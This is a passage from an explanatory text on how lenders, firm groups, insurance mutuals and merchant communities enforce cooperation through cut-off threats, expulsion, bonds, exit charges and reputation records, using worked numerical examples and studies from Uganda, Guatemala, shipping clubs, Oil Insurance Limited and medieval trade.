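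There are reasons to be cautious about the 92.2%. The experiment followed one season of loans, so it measured what farmers expected to happen to defaulters, before anyone had lost a loan because of a fingerprint. The farmers also had very poor alternatives. Only 6.7% had received any formal loan in the previous year, and this lender was the largest source of such loans. Staff had told the fingerprinted farmers, too, that other major rural lenders would be able to look up their records.

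A lender can use the price of future loans in a similar way. Giné and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Karlan and Zinman in South African cities, where a lender made the interest rate on future loans depend on repayment of the current one. The lender told borrowers this only after they had agreed to their loans, so any difference in repayment had to come from their later behaviour. Karlan and Zinman found evidence that the incentive changed behaviour.

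### When rival lenders arrive

Uganda in the late 1990s provides a test of the opposite situation, in which borrowers gain other lenders to borrow from. McIntosh, de Janvry and Sadoulet (2004), in *How Rising Competition Among Microfinance Institutions Affects Incumbent Lenders*, followed 766 lending groups of FINCA Uganda, the country's largest microfinance lender, from December 1998 to August 2002, as competitors moved into its territory. Members of each group reported which of eleven other major lenders operated nearby and since when. New lenders choose promising places, so comparing areas with and without competitors would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked at how each group's record changed after a competitor arrived.

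About 6% of FINCA's clients dropped out in a typical four-month period, and the arrival of competitors didn't change that. More borrowers should have defaulted and left if a rival made the threat of a cut-off worthless. But each additional competitor that lent to individuals did reduce the share of clients with excellent repayment records by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 10.6%. Average savings with FINCA were also about $24 lower where such a competitor was present; the overall average was $53.50. The share of clients with very poor records didn't clearly rise, and additional competitors that, like FINCA, lent to large groups were associated with a slightly higher share of excellent records.

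McIntosh and colleagues think that clients were borrowing from other lenders while staying with FINCA. This is an inference, because they couldn't see the other loans, but it matches what loan officers told them. Lenders in Uganda had no formal system for sharing records. Their officers did meet informally and discuss bad payers, which would explain why a defaulter couldn't easily start again elsewhere, but the officers couldn't find out how much an applicant already owed. Sharing word of past defaults preserves the threat of a cut-off, but it doesn't stop a borrower in good standing from taking on more debt than she can repay. McIntosh and Wydick (2005), in *Competition and Microfinance*, model this behaviour and find that the most impatient borrowers take several loans, which worsens the terms lenders offer.

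When competitors arrived offering larger loans to small groups, FINCA clients with large businesses became much more likely to drop out. They had the best outside options, so FINCA's threat to stop lending was weakest against the clients it probably most wanted to keep.

### Dealing in several markets

A party that can't do much damage in one relationship may be able to do more by linking it to others. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies this for collusion between firms that compete with each other in more than one market. Colluding firms keep prices high, and each refrains from undercutting the others because it fears a price war.

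Suppose two firms have an agreement in each of two markets, with a δ of 0.9, and each would notice at once if the other cheated. In the first market, a firm gains 5 by cheating and loses 2 a year if the agreement ends, so L is 18 and it complies. In the second, it gains 10 by cheating but loses only 0.5 a year, so L is 4.5 and it cheats. Now suppose each firm will end both agreements if the other breaks either. A firm that cheats would then do best to cheat in both markets at once, but it would gain 15 and lose 22.5, so it complies in both.

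The first market has 13 of deterrence to spare, which can cover the second market's shortfall of 5.5 if the two are linked. Linking two markets adds nothing when they are alike, because the gain from cheating doubles along with the loss. Bernheim and Whinston therefore set out the conditions under which contact in several markets helps firms collude. Daripa's villagers, similarly, could borrow only against spare deterrence of this kind.

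Linking markets has two drawbacks. If a firm mistakes bad luck for cheating, the resulting quarrel spreads from one market to the other. Firms that can use the link to enforce a safety agreement can also use it to enforce a price agreement, which is why competition authorities worry about linking.

### Exchanging hostages

Parties can also strengthen a weak threat by putting something at risk in advance. Economists call what they put at risk a hostage, after the old practice of rulers exchanging relatives to secure a treaty. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applies the idea to business relationships. He distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts meant to protect a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. He argues that both appear mainly where someone has made a specialised investment that can't be undone.

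A specialised investment can itself serve as the hostage. If two manufacturers each build a plant that is useful only for supplying the other, each lowers what it could earn elsewhere. This raises L by widening the gap between what each earns inside the relationship and what it could earn outside it.

A cash bond works more directly. The company with the better outside option had an L of 4.5. If it gains 4 by skipping the test and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, it must stand to lose 16 to be deterred. A bond of 11.5, forfeited on a proven breach, makes up the difference. Because the company hands over the money beforehand, a bond also avoids part of the judgment-proof problem, and the money can compensate whoever the breach harmed. A company's willingness to post a bond may be evidence that it doesn't plan to cheat, since a bond would be more expensive for a company that does.

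A hostage, such as a bond, moves the credibility problem to whoever holds it. A holder that gains by keeping the bond will want to keep it even if there was no breach, and one that gains by returning it may do so even after a breach. If the hostage is precious to its owner but worthless to the holder, the holder isn't tempted to keep it without cause, but nobody is compensated for a breach. The usual solution is to give the bond to a neutral party with clear rules for releasing it, which works only if that party can tell whether a breach happened. Bonds are also expensive because the money sits idle.

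### Last rounds and outright winners

The formula for L assumes that there is always a next period. Suppose instead that two companies know they will deal with each other for exactly ten years. In year ten they have no future dealing to lose, so L is zero and each cheats if it gains by doing so. Both can predict this in year nine, so cheating then loses them no future cooperation, and each cheats in that year too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

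An uncertain ending is much less damaging. If the company with a δ of 0.9 learns of an extra 10% chance each year that the relationship will end, its δ falls to 0.81. With a difference of 2, L drops from 18 to about 8.5. That seriously weakens deterrence, but cooperation does not unravel. The danger is greater when everyone knows the end date, or when one side privately knows that it is about to leave. A company close to bankruptcy may be in this position, and it may also be too poor for damages to deter it.

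The problem affects any sanction that consists only of lost dealings. Bulow and Rogoff mention an argument by Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz that the wish to keep borrowing can motivate repayment only if the relationship has no fixed end. They add that a contract backed by legal rights doesn't need an open-ended relationship. Neither does a bond, because it can still be forfeited in the last year.

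A party that expects to win outright also faces a last round, because it won't need the others once it dominates the market. Their threat to stop dealing with it matters only if it fails to win. Suppose the company in the first row of the table is certain to be caught if it skips the test. Skipping would gain it 4 and lose it 18, so it complies. Now suppose the time saved by skipping also gives it an even chance of dominating the market, which would be worth another 12 to it. Its expected gain rises to 4 plus half of 12, or 10, and its expected loss falls to half of 18, or 9, so it skips the test.

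A company discounts its rivals' threats according to its own estimate of its chances of winning, even if that estimate is wrong. Frontier AI developers, for example, may be in a race. If three of them each believe they have a 50% chance of winning outright, each will discount the others' threats by half, even though their estimates can't all be correct.

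## Expulsion, and when it frees the member

A lender can refuse a defaulter on its own, but group members must agree to expel someone, and then manage with a smaller group or find a replacement. Wydick (2000), in *Group Lending under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device*, compares a borrowing group to a jury. When a member can't pay, the others decide whether she was unlucky or careless, then help her or expel her.

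### When a group would rather expel than forgive

In the model, two partners borrow from a cheap lender, and each is liable for both loans. Each can invest her whole loan or spend part of it on herself, which makes her project more likely to fail. (Borrowers in Guatemala, where Wydick did his fieldwork, rarely gambled on risky projects. He heard of only one clear case, a street vendor who kept too many umbrellas in stock, apparently hoping for rain.)

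Suppose Ana's project fails and Rosa's succeeds. Rosa can pay Ana's share and keep her as a partner, or expel her once the current loan ends and choose someone else. The lender won't lend to an expelled member, who then has to go to a moneylender. In this part of Guatemala, moneylenders charged up to ten times the cheap lender's 3% a month. Ana's loss from expulsion, L, is therefore the extra interest she would pay from then on, with later years discounted as before.

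If Ana was careless, Rosa might find evidence of it, in which case she expels Ana. If Rosa finds none, she has to guess whether Ana was careless, and her best guess depends on how much she usually sees.

Suppose a careful borrower's project succeeds 90% of the time and a careless borrower's 60%, and that a quarter of the people who could replace Ana are careless. Rosa can follow a strict rule and expel Ana after any failure, or a lenient rule and expel her only on evidence that she was careless.

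| If Ana is careless and fails, Rosa finds out | Extra risk of expulsion from being careless, strict rule | Extra risk, lenient rule | Chance that Ana was careless if she failed and Rosa found no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 30 points | 20 points | 40% |
| 90% of the time | 30 points | 36 points | 12% |

Under the strict rule, a careful borrower faces a 10% risk of expulsion and a careless one faces 40%, so carelessness adds 30 points. Under the lenient rule, a careful borrower faces no risk, and a careless one faces 36% if Rosa detects carelessness 90% of the time. Carelessness then adds 36 points, so the lenient rule deters it more and also protects borrowers who were merely unlucky.

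The last column shows what Rosa would want to do after a failure. If she usually finds out and has found nothing, Ana is a better risk than a newcomer (12% against 25%), so Rosa keeps her. If Rosa often misses things, Ana is a worse risk (40%), so Rosa replaces her. With these numbers, Rosa prefers to keep Ana when she finds out more than 75% of the time, and the lenient rule deters more than the strict one above the same threshold. The two thresholds always coincide in Wydick's model, so the rule that deters best is also the one Rosa would want to carry out.

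The threat of expulsion is credible only because Rosa can replace Ana without losing anything. Without a queue of applicants, expelling a partner could end the group, and Rosa might prefer a somewhat careless partner to none. The threat can also fail if members need the offender for something else. Villagers in rural Guatemala told of a midwife who didn't repay her share of a loan. The other women in her group couldn't realistically expel her because they might have lost her help in childbirth.

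Wydick then adds social penalties, which can make up for poor information. The less often partners detect carelessness, the harsher the penalty has to be when they do. He concludes that borrowers who work close together can probably deter each other with the threat of expulsion alone, while scattered ones may also need social penalties.

### Expulsions in Guatemala

The evidence comes from a 1994 survey of 137 borrowing groups in and around the city of Quetzaltenango and a 1999 follow-up with 51 of them. The groups usually had three to five members and borrowed from FUNDAP, a local foundation.

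Of the 137 groups, 22 had expelled someone for misusing a loan. Members had resigned from perhaps 20 more, usually after failing to repay their share, and some of them presumably left before the group could expel them. So between a sixth and just under a third of the groups had pushed somebody out. In the follow-up, expulsions accounted for about a third of all departures over five years, and about two-thirds of departures by members who stayed in the area.

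Expulsions were common partly because borrowers often knew little about each other's finances when they formed a group. About 64% described their partners as friends, but only 17% as business associates. They found out who was reliable by borrowing together. Close monitoring seems to have made expulsion less necessary, since only one of the 22 groups had clearly expelled a member whose business was near the others' and whose weekly sales they knew.

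Wydick also asked borrowers why they repaid, and let them give more than one answer. About 86% said a major reason was to keep access to future loans, and 17% said it was to stay close to the other members. That suggests expulsion hurts mainly because it ends access to credit. These are self-reports, but the statistical analysis supports the same conclusion. Wydick (1999), in *Can Social Cohesion Be Harnessed to Repair Market Failures?*, found that monitoring improved the groups' performance by encouraging members to insure each other, while friendship had no clear overall effect. Friends may invest more carefully for each other's sake, but they may also be reluctant to press each other for money.

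In 119 of the groups, at least one member had suffered an unavoidable setback, and in about 90% of these the others had helped, typically with a loan. Groups that helped frequently were on average 0.22 days late with a payment, while those that never helped were 11.72 days late. But only about a dozen groups never helped, and a failing group is likely both to pay late and not to help its members, so the gap may be weak evidence of what help achieves.

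Group members can vote someone out, but the penalty depends on the lender refusing to deal with that person afterward. Wydick calls this refusal the "backbone" of the group's discipline. He thinks a well-run non-profit lender might do better with a local monopoly, because expulsion loses its force once a defaulter can borrow elsewhere.

### Voting people out of a game

In the laboratory, experimenters can decide what happens to people after expulsion. For *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) recruited 128 students at Brown University and put them in groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 experimental dollars and chose how many to put in a common pot. Each dollar in the pot paid 0.2 to every member of the group, so contributing a dollar earned the group 3.2 in total but left the contributor 0.8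 worse off.

Without expulsion, players contributed 67% of their money in the first round, 31% in the third and 8% in the last.

Other games let players vote to expel one another after every round except the last. If at least half of the group voted against someone, that player moved to a second group for the rest of the game. Each person who voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar, or about one real cent. Members of the second group received only 5 experimental dollars a round and could not vote.

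Half of the students played a game without expulsion and then one with it, in which they contributed 83% in the first round and about 98% by the twelfth. The other students played two games with expulsion, and by the later rounds of the second, everyone in the main group contributed everything.

The groups expelled few people. Those that had first played without expulsion threw out an average of 4.5 of their 16 players. Those that played two games with expulsion threw out an average of 2.25 in the first and 1.25 in the second. The groups expelled only the lowest contributor, or occasionally the two lowest. Players who received some votes but not enough to be expelled usually contributed more in the next round, so a vote also served as a warning.

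Expulsion was a severe punishment because of how the experimenters set up the second group. If 14 players remained in the main group and all contributed everything, each earned 28 experimental dollars a round. An expelled player usually earned about 5, because the second group never had enough members for contributing to pay off. A player expelled with ten rounds to go would lose about 230 experimental dollars, or $8 in real money, in a session where the average student earned about $25. Holding back everything for one round gained a player only 8 experimental dollars.

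Contributions fell sharply in the fifteenth round, when there was no vote left to come. Cinyabuguma and colleagues take this as a sign that people had cooperated mainly out of fear of expulsion, and think the threat may even have kept them from learning to trust one another. Contributions had fallen less steeply at the end of other experiments, in which players could talk to each other or high contributors played together.

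Voting to expel someone carried only a tiny fee, but voters also gave up whatever the expelled player would have contributed. Most expelled players had put something in, on average just over 6 dollars, which was worth about 1.20 a round to each remaining member. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that if all the players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, they would never vote to expel anyone. Some players were evidently willing to lose money to get rid of free riders. Companies with shareholders may be less willing, so their votes to expel would need to leave them no worse off.

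A lender in Guatemala and an experimenter at Brown, both outside the members' groups, made sure that members lost a lot if they were expelled. Nobody is required to do that in a liability pool.

### What an expelled firm saves

Take five identical firms. Each has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $50 billion more than the firm can pay. The firm at fault then fails, and the other four pay its victims $12.5 billion each. The yearly cost to each firm, on average, is

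4 × 1% × $12.5 billion = $0.5 billion

(This ignores the small chance of two accidents in one year.)

In return, the other four cover the firm's own victims, which is worth 1% of $50 billion, or another $0.5 billion a year. But an accident of this size would wipe out the firm's owners with or without the pool, so the cover benefits only the victims. If the others expel the firm, its owners therefore save $0.5 billion a year and lose nothing.

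This changes if the firm needs cover to do business, because a licence requires it or customers insist on it. Suppose each firm earns $3 billion a year before paying for cover. Inside the pool, it keeps $2.5 billion. What it keeps after expulsion depends on the cover it has to buy. An outside insurer would expect to pay out $0.5 billion a year on a careful firm and might well charge $1 billion, because it must be able to find $50 billion at short notice. With a discount factor of 0.9, L is nine times the yearly drop in what the firm keeps, as in the formula for lost future dealing. The last column of the table gives the chance of expulsion needed to deter a firm from a shortcut that would gain it $1 billion.

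| After expulsion | Profit inside | Profit outside | L | Chance of expulsion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm needs no cover | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | −$4.5 billion | No chance is high enough |
| It must buy cover for $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | $4.5 billion | 22% |
| It must have cover, and nobody sells it | $2.5 billion | $0 | $22.5 billion | 4.4% |

The pool's rules are the same in all three rows. In the first row, expulsion leaves the firm $4.5 billion better off, and better monitoring only makes that gain more likely. In the last row, expulsion forces the firm to close, so even a small chance of it deters the firm.

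The remaining four firms save nothing by expelling an average member. They have one firm fewer to pay for, but also one firm fewer to share the bills with. Each now has three partners and pays a third of any accident, or about $16.7 billion, so its expected yearly cost is

3 × 1% × $16.7 billion = $0.5 billion

Accidents they have to pay for are now rarer (a 3% chance each year instead of 4%), but each one costs them more. These changes offset each other, so a member expects to pay $0.5 billion whatever the size of the pool, as long as the firms are equally risky.

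The remaining firms do gain by expelling a careless member. Suppose one of the five raises its risk of an accident from 1% to 3%. Each of the other four then expects to pay $0.75 billion a year, half of it for the careless firm and half for its three careful partners. Expelling the careless firm brings each firm's expected cost back to $0.5 billion. The four save $1 billion a year between them, so they have good reason to carry out the threat, and the credibility condition holds.

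If the careless firm needs no cover, it also gains, since it stops paying $0.5 billion a year for the others. All five firms could then vote for the expulsion and gain $1.5 billion a year in total. The careless firm's future victims would lose cover worth exactly that amount, 3% of $50 billion.

A firm in this position could also resign, and so could the careful firms. Each would save $0.5 billion a year by leaving, while those that stayed would keep paying $0.5 billion. If membership brings nothing else, such a pool should shrink until no members are left.

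Wydick's juries can also wait until a project fails before judging the borrower, as Ana's partner can. These firms can't wait for an accident, since it would bankrupt the firm that caused it. They have to expel a member before then, on the evidence of a skipped test or a bad inspection, which is easier to dispute than a $50 billion accident.

### Pools by contract and pools by statute

The arithmetic assumes that an expelled firm stops paying. That is normal for a pool by contract, in which firms agree to share losses and set the terms for ending membership. Unless the agreement says otherwise, an expelled member owes nothing for accidents that happen after its expulsion.

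In a pool created by statute, the law imposes the duty to pay, usually on every firm that does a certain kind of business or holds a certain licence. American reactor operators are in such a pool. If the firms in a statutory pool have a trade body, they might expel a member from it, but that firm would still owe its share of everyone else's accidents. It would keep $2.5 billion a year before and after the vote, so L would be zero, apart from whatever else the trade body did for it. A statute removes the reward for being expelled, but it also makes expulsion almost meaningless. Any real penalty has to come from whoever can stop the firm from operating, usually the regulator.

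A legislature can also combine the two by requiring firms to have cover and letting private pools decide whom to cover. Expulsion then falls in the second or third row of the table, depending on what other cover is for sale. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes something close to this for businesses that sell or use AI systems, with compulsory pools that could suspend a careless member's cover. Suspension would hurt the member only if it had to stop the activity until it got its cover back. If it could carry on uncovered without paying in, the case would belong in the first row.

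### Leaving a shipowners' club

Shipowners have run pools by contract since the nineteenth century through Protection and Indemnity clubs. These are non-profit insurers, owned by their members, that cover claims by third parties such as injured crew or the owners of lost cargo. Afroze traces the first club to 1855, when new laws had exposed shipowners to liabilities that ordinary marine insurers didn't want to cover. Twelve clubs now form the International Group, which covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

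Expulsion from a shipowners' insurance club hurts the owner for two reasons that don't apply to the five firms. Most claims are far smaller than the owner's wealth, so the cover protects the owner as well as the victims. The owner also needs the cover to trade, since many countries require it by law. Afroze says clubs make cover conditional on safety standards, crew training and environmental rules, and can raise a careless member's fees or refuse to cover it.

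An owner whose club turns it away can apply to the other eleven, so in principle it has a good outside option. But the clubs share any claim above $10 million, so each has reason to care about which ships the others insure. A ship that several clubs turn down has to look outside the Group, where little of the market remains. The clubs therefore influence a member's outside option as well as the benefits of membership.

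Clubs also charge members for leaving. A club sets its premiums before it knows what a year's claims will cost. If they cost more than expected, it can ask everyone who was a member that year to pay extra, sometimes years later, because a mutual has no outside shareholders to absorb the loss. The West of England club, for example, paid out more in claims and expenses than it earned in premiums in the year to February 2025, with a combined ratio of 103.9%, according to Bowsher (2026), in *Class 1 and Class 2 Policy Year Balances and Financial Position*. The following year the ratio was 98.0%.

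A member that leaves can generally settle its share of these possible bills by paying a release call, a percentage of its past premiums that the club sets. Suppose an owner paid $1 million a year, three years are still open, and the release call is 15% of each year's premium. The owner pays $450,000 to leave. If claims turn out as expected, members who stayed pay nothing extra for those years, so the $450,000 was a real cost of leaving. If claims turn out badly, the owner may have paid less than it would have owed for those years had it stayed.

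The clubs have also agreed to limit competition for each other's members. A club that takes on a ship from another club generally may not undercut the old club's price for the first year. This makes it harder for an owner with a bad record to escape a price rise by moving. It also protects the clubs from competition, which is why such rules draw attention from competition authorities.

It's hard to tell how often clubs expel members for carelessness, because a club can get rid of an owner without formally expelling it, by declining to renew its cover or by quoting a price the owner won't accept. A count of formal expulsions would miss both, much as the Guatemalan figure of 22 groups misses the members who resigned before they could be expelled.

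### Leaving Oil Insurance Limited

Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) is a Bermuda insurer owned by the energy companies it insures. Sixteen companies formed it in December 1971, when commercial insurers were offering less cover for oil operations, according to HMRC's *Oil Taxation Manual*, a guide for British tax officials. *A Guide to Oil Insurance Limited (OIL)* (2013), which the insurance broker Marsh wrote with OIL's help, puts its membership at 55 and its insured assets at about $2.3 trillion. OIL paid for damage to members' own property, the control of runaway wells and sudden pollution, usually up to $300 million per accident. As with shipping, the money went mainly to companies that were still in business and wanted it.

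OIL pools each year's losses, and that year's members pay them off over the next five years. If a company could leave after a bad year without paying, the others would have to cover its share, so OIL charges a withdrawal premium, due immediately. Marsh describes the premium, in simple terms, as what the member would have paid over the next five years had it stayed.

Suppose a company's share of losses is the same $20 million every year, and it pays each year's share in five yearly instalments of $4 million. In a normal year it pays one instalment for each of the past five years, or $20 million. If it leaves, it still owes five instalments for the latest year, four for the year before, then three, two and one, for a total of 15 instalments, or $60 million.

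The company would have paid the same $60 million for those past losses if it had stayed, but more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slower payments would cost about $47 million in today's money, so leaving costs the company only about $13 million extra. An exit charge for past losses stops members from escaping a debt, but most of it isn't a punishment. Marsh similarly says that the liability may make leaving easier, because auditors typically make members show it in their accounts and so members have already taken the loss.

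Events in 2006 and 2007 suggest that the charge doesn't hold members who want to leave. OIL had paid heavily for Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. The Royal Gazette's *OIL loses 13 shareholder members* reported that nine of OIL's 83 members left on 1 January 2007 and that another 13 would follow by the middle of the year, 12 because they had given notice and one because a merger had made it ineligible. Insurance Post's *OIL to lose 9 members at 1/1* put the first nine at about 12% of OIL's risk-weighted assets. They are probably the nine companies that, according to Insurance Insider's *OIL leak costs ex-members $200mn*, faced a collective bill of $200 million for leaving, or about $22 million each.

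Nine of the 12 that gave notice were regulated utilities. Most oil companies had gained from the jump in energy prices after the hurricanes, but World Insurance Report's *The Oil Group of Companies* says that very few utilities had, and that they had little or no ability to absorb their losses. They owed their share of the hurricane losses whether they stayed or not, so their choice depended on whether future cover was worth its price. OIL then limited its cover for Atlantic storms and made the members with assets in their path pay for most of the worst losses, which was a way to keep low-risk members without expelling the high-risk ones.

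Outside options have also determined whether other energy mutuals survived. A presentation by The OIL Group of Companies (2012) describes one that 16 petroleum companies set up in 1993 because commercial insurers were overcharging. It never had a loss, and its members closed it in 1999, when commercial prices had become reasonable again.

No company in this record appears to have lost its place for carelessness. Of the 22 members that OIL lost in 2007, 21 chose to leave. In 2013, OIL could end a member's cover if the member didn't pay its premiums, let its finances deteriorate or stopped meeting the entry requirements. Applicants had to show a record of high safety standards, so OIL might have been able to end a careless company's cover on the last of these grounds, but it didn't require engineering inspections.

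Members also couldn't easily see which of them was careless. OIL used to give them detailed information about one another's losses but stopped in the early 2000s because of antitrust concerns, according to *A challenging year*, an article by its chief operating officer, Hutchings. It later replaced the details with anonymous comparisons, which show members whether they are doing better or worse than the rest but not who is doing worst. A group that doesn't know whom to blame can't use expulsion as a threat, so a price that rises with a member's own losses is the more practical sanction. Members were due to vote on such a price in 2013.

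Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) has changed its terms over time. HMRC's manual mentions a minimum commitment of five years, but by 2013 a member could leave on any 31 December with 90 days' notice. OIL has since announced a complete overhaul of its shareholder agreement and premium plan, so the current rules may differ from those in Marsh's guide.

### How large an exit charge would have to be

A charge like OIL's would do little to keep any of the five firms from leaving. OIL has losses to share every year, so a member that leaves always owes something, but the five firms share only the losses from rare disasters. There is roughly an 82% chance that none of a firm's four partners has had an accident in the past five years, in which case the firm can leave without paying.

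To make expulsion a penalty, the firms would have to charge an expelled member for the years ahead. An expelled firm that needs no cover saves $0.5 billion a year, worth $4.5 billion today, so a charge of $4.5 billion would only cancel that saving. Suppose a shortcut gains a firm $1 billion and carries a one-in-four chance of expulsion. To deter the shortcut, expulsion must leave the firm at least $4 billion worse off, so the charge must be at least $8.5 billion.

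The firms would have to agree on this sum before anyone broke a rule, and probably set it aside as a bond, because a firm facing expulsion would have a strong incentive to dispute the bill. OIL has a similar requirement on a smaller scale. A member whose credit rating falls too low must post security, usually a bank letter of credit, or pay its premium annually.

As with any bond, it matters who gets the money. If it went to the other four firms, each would receive more than $2 billion for voting to expel the fifth. Paying it into a fund for the expelled firm's future victims would remove that incentive and replace some of the cover those victims had lost.

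## Standing in a trading community

Expelling a member takes a list of members and some way for them to decide together. Traders in an open market often have neither, but if a merchant cheats one of them, others who lost nothing may also refuse to deal with him. This loss of standing can hurt his business far more than losing one customer, but it happens only if people outside the quarrel act on it.

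### Why an uninjured trader would punish

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows how this could work among merchants who rarely meet the same partner twice. To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose two merchants earn $1,000 each if both deal honestly. If only one cheats, the cheater earns $3,000 and the honest partner loses $2,000. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

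Under the merchants' rule, whoever meets the cheat next year cheats him in return. The cheat has to deal honestly that year and take the loss, and then everyone treats him as honest again. Cheating gains him an extra $2,000 this year, but next year he loses $2,000 instead of earning $1,000, a difference of $3,000. The rule deters him if his discount factor is at least two-thirds. At the same discount factor he will also accept his punishment, since resisting it would only postpone it by a year.

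A merchant in this game has two reasons to punish the cheat. He takes the cheat's money, and he would become the next target if he failed to punish when the rule required it. In a boycott, the punisher gives up a profitable sale, so only the second reason applies. In theory, that threat deals with the second-order free-rider problem, in which each merchant leaves the punishing to others.

Traders need a lot of information to follow the rule, though. A merchant who hears that his new partner took someone's money last year has to know whether it was theft or a deserved punishment, and that depends on what the person who lost the money did the year before. Milgrom and colleagues cite Michihiro Kandori's doctoral thesis, which showed that traders in this kind of game need to know at least two periods of each partner's history.

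Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) sets out two ways for a community to manage with less information. In the first, people know only what has happened to them. Anyone who has been cheated starts cheating everybody, and so do their victims. In a community of ten, one cheat and his victim can become four cheats after one more round of meetings, eight after two and ten after three. If people are patient enough, the prospect of this collapse stops anyone from starting it. But the punishment also falls on innocent people, and a single misunderstanding can set it off. Milgrom and colleagues report that Kandori called such a system "brittle". *Ostracism and Forgiveness* by Ali and Miller (2016) adds that a victim may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse, so the threat may not be credible.

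In Kandori's model, each trader carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes in a fixed way according to what the trader does. Traders need to see only their partner's current label. Kandori found that labels can support any outcome that benefits everyone, but he assumes that somebody updates them correctly.

### The judge's record

Milgrom and colleagues offer one answer to who that might be. Merchants at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European commerce in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, often promised to deliver goods or pay for them later. Once a fair was over, nobody could easily seize the goods of a merchant from a distant town. Merchants had developed their own commercial code, the law merchant, but the judges who applied it had limited power to enforce their rulings.

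In the model, the judge keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Before a deal, each trader can pay a fee to ask whether the other has any. If a trader who paid the fee is then cheated, he can complain, at some expense, and the judge can award him damages. The judge can't force the cheat to pay, but records the judgment if it goes unpaid.

Suppose the fee is $100, a complaint costs $500, and a fifth of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. Each trader's discount factor is 0.9. A trader in good standing earns $900 a year after the fee, so his future at the fairs is worth nine times that, or $8,100, and he will pay any judgment that costs him less. Cheating gains him $2,000, so a judgment has to cost him at least that much to deter him. A $2,500 judgment gives the victim $2,000, which makes the $500 complaint worthwhile.

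If a judge orders a payment of $10,000, the cheat will leave the fairs rather than pay, so the victim gets no money and future victims who expect this won't bother to complain. If the cheat's discount factor is 0.5, his future trade at the fairs is worth only $900, and he would refuse to pay any judgment large enough to deter him. The record raises p, but a cheat still can't lose more than his future trade is worth.

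Traders refuse to deal with a man who has an unpaid judgment because he has no standing left to lose and would cheat them. They also have a reason to check first, because a trader who doesn't check can't complain if he is cheated. Each trader serves the community by protecting himself, and he only needs to know whether the person he is dealing with has an unpaid judgment.

The system can keep traders honest under fairly bad conditions. In the paper's most demanding example, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal, the fee takes a third of the profit, and half of any payment is lost, yet traders with a discount factor of 0.9 still behave honestly. A corrupt judge is a bigger danger. Milgrom and colleagues find that traders can resist a judge who threatens to damage their reputations, because anyone who pays once can expect to pay repeatedly. They think it would be harder to stop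 a judge from taking money to hide an unpaid judgment.

Historians dispute how much of this happened. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. A column by Ogilvie, republished by Naked Capitalism (2015), says there were no private judges and that a public court sat throughout each fair. This counts heavily against using the fairs as proof that merchants can do without the state. It matters less for the model, which depends on the record and allows the judge to be a local official. But Milgrom and colleagues say the fairs could lock up a cheat, which makes a boycott less necessary, so the fairs are weak evidence for how much a boycott can do alone.

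### The Maghribi traders

The best-known example of enforcement by reputation is the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They left letters and other papers in the Cairo geniza, a synagogue's store of old documents. They relied on agents overseas, who could steal from them or lie about prices. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argues that the law could do little about this, so the traders formed a coalition built on reputation. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, describes the coalition as a set of shared expectations, unwritten contracts and channels for passing on news. Members employed other members as agents, and none would employ an agent who had cheated any of them.

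Greif argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing to a cheat would hire someone else, because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose an agent could steal 20, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that his job will end for reasons unrelated to his conduct. An agent with a clean record would then find another job straight away, so if he stole he would lose this job and every later one. If his discount factor is 0.9, his employer can keep him honest by paying about 2.2 a year more than he could earn outside the coalition. A known cheat has only this job to lose, because nobody else will hire him whatever he does. That lowers his effective discount factor to 0.72, and his employer would have to pay about 7.8 a year more than he could earn outside.

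This reasoning holds only while each merchant expects the others to refuse the cheat. If they would all hire him, he has as much to lose by cheating again as anyone else, and no merchant gains by turning him down.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, arguing that none of the examples offered as evidence shows a coalition at work and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Their 2008 working paper adds that the Maghribis did business with outsiders. They do accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally. In his reply, *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders: Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie*, Greif argues that the courts played only a marginal part in long-distance trade.

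Both sides therefore think that informal ties helped keep agents honest. They disagree about whether merchants who had not been harmed refused, as a group, to hire a cheat, which is the behaviour economists cite the case for. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (2008) offers a different model of the traders' punishments, meant to be closer to their actual practice. The model includes "formal friendships", in which merchants acted as each other's agents without pay. An agent who cheated such a friend could lose his work as an agent, the friendship and the friend's unpaid services all at once, perhaps without any coalition to punish him.

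### New York's diamond dealers

In 1992 the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described a modern case, the diamond trade in New York. Dealers there often bought stones on credit with only a spoken agreement. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take disputes to the club's own arbitrators, who knew the trade, instead of going to court.

The club normally kept an arbitrator's ruling private if the loser paid. If he didn't, the club posted notice of his default and sent it to diamond exchanges in other cities. As in the law merchant model, the club publicized unpaid debts rather than every dispute, so a dealer could protect his reputation by paying.

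Many of the dealers also belonged to close-knit Orthodox Jewish communities, so a defaulter could lose social collateral as well as business. Courts could enforce an arbitrator's award. The case shows that a trade can rely mostly on reputation, but it doesn't separate the effect of reputation from the effects of family, religion and the law.

### Why a witness might keep quiet

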